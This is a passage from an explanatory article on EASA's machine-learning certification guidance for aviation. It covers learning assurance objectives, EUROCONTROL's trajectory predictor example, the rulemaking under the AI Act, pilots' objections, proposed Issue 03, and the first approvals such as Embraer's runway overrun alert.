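After training, the applicant measures the model's performance on the test set (LM-09) and checks the model against its requirements (LM-10). Further objectives cover disturbances whose effects an average error rate can hide. For stability (LM-11), the applicant examines how much the model changes if engineers replace some training examples, add noise or introduce labelling errors.

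To show robustness (LM-12), the applicant tests the model with disturbed inputs. The tests should include sensor noise, edge cases such as snow or fog, adversarial inputs, and inputs at the limits of the operational design domain (ODD). EASA also considered formal methods promising for this purpose. Engineers use them to prove mathematically that the output stays within limits for every input in a region, rather than testing a selection. In 2021 the proofs covered only small regions, such as slight variations of one image.

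*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) finds that formal methods can now give strong guarantees for selected properties. It also argues that statistical testing alone cannot satisfy EASA's objectives, because no finite test set can certify correctness for every input. This reasoning holds for robustness across the whole ODD, but LM-04 is a probabilistic objective, which a large enough test set can support.

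Another approach is to look inside the model. Schlichting and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network to locate points on a runway and broke its internal representation into parts that people can interpret. The network's predictions relied largely on the meaningful parts. This method could expose a network that uses the wrong cues, like the one that recognised wolves by the snow, but it doesn't give the safety assessment a failure rate.

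### Conversion and the final checks

Engineers produce the inference model by removing the parts needed only for training, changing the file format and adapting the model to its new hardware. At this stage EASA allows only optimisations that leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Rounding the parameters (quantisation) or deleting some of them (pruning) can alter the outputs, so engineers should make those changes earlier, so that verification of the trained model covers them (LM-06).

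Under IMP-04, the applicant should list the properties the model must keep and verify that the conversion preserves them. EASA expected this to require specialised techniques such as formal methods, which it acknowledged have limits. The applicant should also assess differences between the training and operational hardware, such as in arithmetic precision (IMP-05), then repeat the performance, requirements and robustness tests on the inference model (IMP-06 to IMP-08). Existing standards cover much of the software and hardware work, but not the peculiarities of graphics processors, whose timing can be hard to predict.

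Under DM-11, independent reviewers reassess the ODD, check that all three data sets are complete and representative, and confirm that the model has achieved the promised generalisation and robustness. EASA said it might require this review only for more critical systems.

### A worked case: predicting climb and descent rates

The trajectory predictor is one of the most detailed examples in the concept paper. EUROCONTROL, which manages air traffic flow across Europe, developed this neural network to replace an older calculation based on aircraft performance tables.

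The engineers took flight records from January 2018 to September 2020 and computed the actual climb rates from successive points on each flight path, so they did not need people to label the data. They smoothed the rates and removed cruise segments, along with flights that climbed and descended repeatedly. According to EASA, they also removed climb rates above 1,000 feet per minute as physically unrealistic. Airliners routinely climb faster than that, and the filter removed only about 0.1% of the samples, so the threshold is probably a misprint.

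EASA argues that the data are complete because the period is long and thousands of people use the database every day. It argues that they are representative because the database covers the whole geographical area. It reports no cell counts or statistical tests for either claim.

About 370 million samples remained. The engineers set aside 5% at random for testing and 20% of the rest for validation. EASA gives the size of the test set as 25 million, but 5% of 370 million is 18.5 million. A bigger concern than the size of the test set is whether it was independent of the training set. At around 30,000 flights a day, a typical flight would have contributed a dozen samples or more. If the engineers split the data by sample rather than by flight, samples from the same climb ended up in both sets.

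The network has six hidden layers, with 512 neurons in each of the first two and 64 in the last. The engineers began with about 40 candidate inputs and estimated the importance of each. The final list has ten, including the aircraft type, the operator and the locations of the airports, but no weather data.

In EASA's plots of the test results, the network's predictions are much closer to the actual climb rates than the old method's. The engineers also replayed three days of traffic from 2020. The network improved the average result by 4.6% to 6.1% over the old method, and the worst case by 8.5% to 11%, although EASA does not explain what the underlying figures measure. Two of the days, 14 February and 10 August, fall within the period of the training data, so the network had probably learned from many of the same flights. The improvement was smallest on 18 December, the only day outside that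 period.

EASA wrote that the engineers had carried out most of the learning assurance activities. However, the example has no entry for the generalisation guarantee (LM-04) or for checks of the trained model's bias, variance, stability and robustness. It also has none for the preservation of the model's properties after conversion (IMP-04) or for the independent review (DM-11). These missing parts include most of what distinguishes learning assurance from ordinary testing, although the example, like the one for the landing aid, was not meant to be complete, and the system is only at SWAL 4.

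The inference model's robustness (IMP-08) "remains to be investigated". The engineers still had to find out how the network would respond to an airport or aircraft type that was not in its training data. The fallback to the old calculation helps only if the surrounding software detects that a prediction is wrong.

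## How have the consultation and later work changed the guidance?

Since 2021 EASA has extended the guidance to every level of AI and started to turn it into rules. The proposed rules keep two of the original limits: a model must not continue learning in service, and EASA would at first restrict how critical an AI system's function can be.

### The 2021 consultation

When it announced Issue 01, EASA said the text had matured over a year and a half and gone through several stages of consultation, including the ten weeks of public comment. EASA didn't name any commenters or list the resulting changes in the announcement. No record of the individual comments seems to be public, so it is unclear what manufacturers, air traffic bodies or pilots' associations objected to, or how EASA answered them.

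The draft, as quoted by Aviation Today, referred to "training/validation/verification data sets", and Issue 01 calls the third set the test set. "Verification" was a confusing name for a data set because aviation engineers use the word for all the work of checking that a product meets its requirements, including reviews and analysis. "Validation" is still ambiguous, because to an avionics engineer it means checking that the requirements themselves are right, while in machine learning a validation set is for comparing candidate models. The change to "test" could have come from a commenter or from EASA's own staff.

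The consultation does not seem to have changed the approach. The draft already contained the main ideas, including learning assurance, the W-shaped process and the emphasis on how a model performs on unseen data.

### Trying out the approach

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* found that a machine-learning workflow could meet the Level D software objectives. It reached the same conclusion about the standards for model-based development, hardware and whole systems.

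The system-level standard was not an obstacle because it treats each component as a black box. Engineers specify what the component must do and check that it does so, whatever technology it uses. At Level D, the software standard doesn't require engineers to measure test coverage, so the problem of coverage in neural networks does not arise.

The study analysed documents under stated assumptions, and no authority approved a system based on it. It left explainability and coverage at higher levels for future work. If its conclusion is right, EASA's new objectives add most from DAL C upwards. EASA's restriction on critical functions begins at DAL B, so for airborne systems the objectives would be both necessary and usable only at DAL C.

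EASA also supported research into the objectives that were hardest to meet, through a Horizon Europe project called Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP). In a September paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists the project's subjects as generalisation, the completeness and representativeness of data, and robustness. These match objectives LM-04, DM-10 and LM-12. EASA calls the subjects "central to making AI assurance practicable", but does not report that MLEAP settled which methods an applicant should use. The gaps that Stefani and colleagues found in their collision-avoidance data suggest that completeness, at least, is still a practical problem.

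### Issue 02: adding Level 2

EASA had planned to cover Level 2 in 2022, but it published *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, Issue 02 of the concept paper, in March 2024. Issue 02 is 283 pages long, up from 174 for Issue 01.

EASA now divides Level 2 into cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B). *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial guide to the later Issue 03, distinguishes them by who sets the goal. It compares a 2A system to a power tool that helps users reach their own goal, and a 2B system to a teammate that shares the goal and communicates about the situation.

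For Level 1, EASA refined the guidance on learning assurance, explainability and ethics. Issue 01 had two ethics objectives, while Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, list eight. These include objectives on users' attachment to the system, unfair bias, environmental impact and the risk of de-skilling, and some of the eight apply only from Level 2.

De-skilling is a notable addition because EASA had left that question to other authorities in 2021. The slides also show EASA moving over-reliance from the ethics assessment to human factors, which makes sense because how much a pilot relies on a landing aid depends partly on what the display shows and how the pilot has trained with it.

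The UK's Military Aviation Authority has also drawn on the paper, which it cites in a 2025 notice. MAA (2025) recommends that early applications use suitable training methods, such as supervised learning on large, high-quality data sets, and then keep the model fixed within a defined operational design domain (ODD). This is close to the scope EASA chose in 2021.

### From guidance to proposed rules

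The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. These requirements apply to aircraft indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the people who write aviation rules on AI have to take them into account.

EASA's response is a rulemaking task called RMT.0742. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the task, names Issue 02 as the basis for the work and divides it into four parts:

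- a regulatory framework for trustworthy AI in aviation
- general means of compliance and guidance to go with it
- changes to the rules in the aviation domains that Article 108 identifies
- changes in other domains, such as aerodromes

EASA lists 17 regulations and frameworks that it intends to amend, including the regulation on initial airworthiness, under which it certifies aircraft designs. In 2021 EASA saw no need to change the certification regulations for airborne Level 1 systems. The AI Act is probably the main reason for the change of plan.

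EASA published the first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It describes the proposal as a new set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning. The 2021 paper did not cover unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data. EASA plans to add reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), knowledge-based systems and generative AI later.

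Much of the 2021 approach remains. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA describes requirements to define the operating domain, show that the data represent it, keep the data sets independent and monitor the system in service. Companies would retrain models offline and introduce each new version through a controlled change process.

The first proposal is general, and EASA intends a second to connect it to the existing regulations for each part of aviation. Until then, a company can see what kind of evidence EASA wants, but not exactly how the requirements will fit into rules such as those for pilot training.

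### The pilots' objections

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain "the sole decision-making authority". It warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. This is an objection to Level 2, where the system may decide or act automatically under human oversight. Conventional autopilots already act automatically, so the objection is strongest for decisions that nobody can explain.

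The ECA also considers "black box" systems unsuitable if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. A strict reading would rule out many neural networks, even at Level 1. EASA accepts that people will not fully understand how a network works, and relies on evidence about the data, testing, explanations and monitors to compensate. The two disagree over whether that evidence can substitute for understanding. It plausibly can for a traffic detector whose output a pilot can check by looking outside, but the argument is weaker for a system whose mistakes the pilot has no independent way to notice.

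The ECA also wants companies to use data from pilots' work only with pilots' collective consent, and wants a legal agreement that compensates pilots collectively for the commercial benefit. The 2021 paper required compliance with data protection law, which protects individuals but does not give a profession a share of the proceeds. EASA would have difficulty settling the question of compensation through a safety rule.

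The consultation on the proposal was due to last three months and closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* on 10 September that EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to comments. Neither those responses nor the second proposal, due in 2026, seems to have appeared by early December.

### Proposed Issue 03: advanced automation

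EASA published a draft of Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) calls it the last concept paper planned under the current AI roadmap. The draft extends the guidance to Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from an explicit store of knowledge. In early December EASA still labelled it "Proposed Issue 3".

| Document | AI levels | Techniques | Status in early December 2026 |
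|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 01 (December 2021) | 1 | Supervised learning | Replaced by Issue 02 |
| Issue 02 (March 2024) | 1 and 2 | Supervised and unsupervised learning | Basis for the rulemaking |
| NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | 1 and 2 | Supervised and unsupervised learning | Comments closed, no final rules |
| Proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) | 0 to 3 | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Comments closed, still a proposal |

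Level 0 is for AI that gathers or analyses information without interacting directly with a user or being linked to decisions. It may suit EUROCONTROL's trajectory predictor better than Level 1A, since the predictor's output goes to other software.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* also describes a "net safety benefit" provision in the draft, which could lower the assurance level by one for an AI system that makes operations safer overall. The provision would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or allow a level below a set floor, and an EASA board would judge each case. EASA could still keep its 2021 rule against reductions inside an AI/ML constituent, because that rule concerned backup from a second item.

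The argument for the provision is that certification has traditionally been based on what happens when a system fails, with no credit for accidents it prevents. A detector that misses some drones may still be much better than a pilot searching alone, so strict assurance requirements that keep it out of the cockpit could make flying less safe. But the benefit is an estimate until the system has been in service for some time, and it shrinks if pilots look outside less because they trust the detector. The proposal would also let systems run in "shadow operations" to gather real-world data, which could show how often the detector is right but would show less about how pilots behave once they depend on it.

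Oversight is the main difficulty at Level 3, and the guide describes two arrangements for it. In remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent system imitates a watchful human. EASA intends both to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires effective human oversight. Delegated oversight seems hard to reconcile with that article because the overseer is a machine. An independent monitor may well be safer than a bored operator, but that would be a reason to change the requirement and wouldn't show that the monitor meets it.

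The draft would also allow limited use of off-the-shelf models, including large language models, with strict limits on criticality and careful evaluation of performance. This would be a considerable change from the 2021 guidance, in which learning assurance starts with the applicant's control of the training data, because a company that buys a language model usually cannot inspect all the data used to train it.

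EASA has a separate approach to AI tools that organisations use in their own work. In a September 2026 paper, EASA suggests that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that check, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. For a tool that drafts hazard scenarios, it is more useful to ask whether someone verifies the output this way than whether the tool belongs at Level 1A or 1B.

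### The timetable and the first approvals

According to press reports in 2021, the first approvals were expected in 2025 and final rules for Levels 1 and 2 in 2026. AIN (2021) described a phased plan that ran to 2035. In the draft concept paper, EASA promised guidance on Levels 2 and 3 within three years. It roughly met that schedule for Level 2, but took five years to produce even a proposal for Level 3.

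The delay at Level 3 may not matter much. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035. The lack of final rules for Level 1 is more of a problem, because companies already have products to certify.

Daedalean's traffic detector, PilotEye, shows how long that can take. Its American partner Avidyne applied to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in December 2021, the month EASA published Issue 01. Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes*, a company account, says the application was for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing aircraft design. EASA was to validate it at the same time. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* reported that Daedalean expected approval by early 2025. In October 2025 the pilots' association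 AOPA wrote that no authority had yet certified a safety-critical AI technology for civil aviation.

Embraer's Runway Overrun Awareness and Alerting System (ROAAS), which warns pilots if the aircraft may not be able to stop on the runway, seems to have reached this stage first. In December 2025 Brazil's aviation authority, ANAC, announced a special condition for it that covers neural networks and machine learning. ANAC classes the system as Level 1 AI because it only gives warnings. Embraer used frozen multi-layer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network, because they run quickly and need little memory.

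EASA approved Embraer's runway overrun awareness and alerting system (ROAAS) for the E-Jet E2 family in July 2026. Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d'Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026) explains that the system repeatedly recalculates the landing during the final approach, using the state of the runway and the aircraft's speed, weight, flap setting and braking capability. The pilots then decide whether to go around or, after touchdown, whether to brake differently.

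The report does not mention neural networks or the concept paper, and AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer's E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) refers only to "predictive algorithms". But the approved system is very probably the one covered by ANAC's special condition. Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* had also named runway overrun alerts as the likely first application in Europe, followed by traffic detection. If it is the same system, EASA's first approval of this kind came about a year later than planned.

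It is harder to establish whether EASA used its own guidance. "Level 1" and "frozen" are terms in EASA's framework, and EASA had planned to base its agreements with early applicants on the concept paper. EASA also has a special condition on trustworthy machine learning, SC-AI-01. Because many project agreements are not public, the approval does not show which, if any, of the 72 objectives Embraer had to meet.

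Unsurprisingly, a system like this came before one that reads camera images. Its inputs are a modest number of physical quantities with known ranges, so engineers can define the ODD and look for gaps in the data much more easily. The approval is therefore weak evidence that the objectives work for image networks, which motivated much of the 2021 guidance.

### The American approach

EASA published general guidance before it had certified any machine learning applications, while the FAA has mostly worked out its requirements project by project. The FAA and the applicant use issue papers to record how existing rules apply to an unusual design, much as EASA uses Certification Review Items.

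Publishing guidance early helps companies that have to collect data years before they apply. If a company learns at the end of a project that it needed an independent test set, it may have to repeat much of the work. Public guidance also lets outsiders criticise the requirements and other authorities borrow from them.

The drawback is that EASA had to write objectives before anyone had tried to meet them in a full certification project. Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, told AOPA that "no practical test of the new concepts had begun" before the traffic detector project. EASA demanded generalisation guarantees, for example, before there were useful bounds for large networks.

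Working through individual projects exposes that sort of problem sooner, because the authority has to decide what evidence is enough for a particular system. It also means a simple product doesn't have to wait for experts to agree on general theory. But the first applicants have a lot of influence over the requirements, later applicants may not know what the authority accepted, and an answer that works for a runway alert may not help much with a camera.

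The record so far does not show that either approach is faster. The traffic detector was under review by both agencies and missed its expected date. The runway alert was approved through a special condition for one product, a project-by-project method, although ANAC described it in terms that EASA had already published.

For a company that wants to sell in both markets, the bigger concern is having to produce two sets of evidence. WG-114/G-34, a joint working group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE, has been drafting an industry standard for machine learning in aviation. If both agencies accept it as a means of compliance, an applicant could use much of the same evidence for each, even if the agencies still write their requirements differently.
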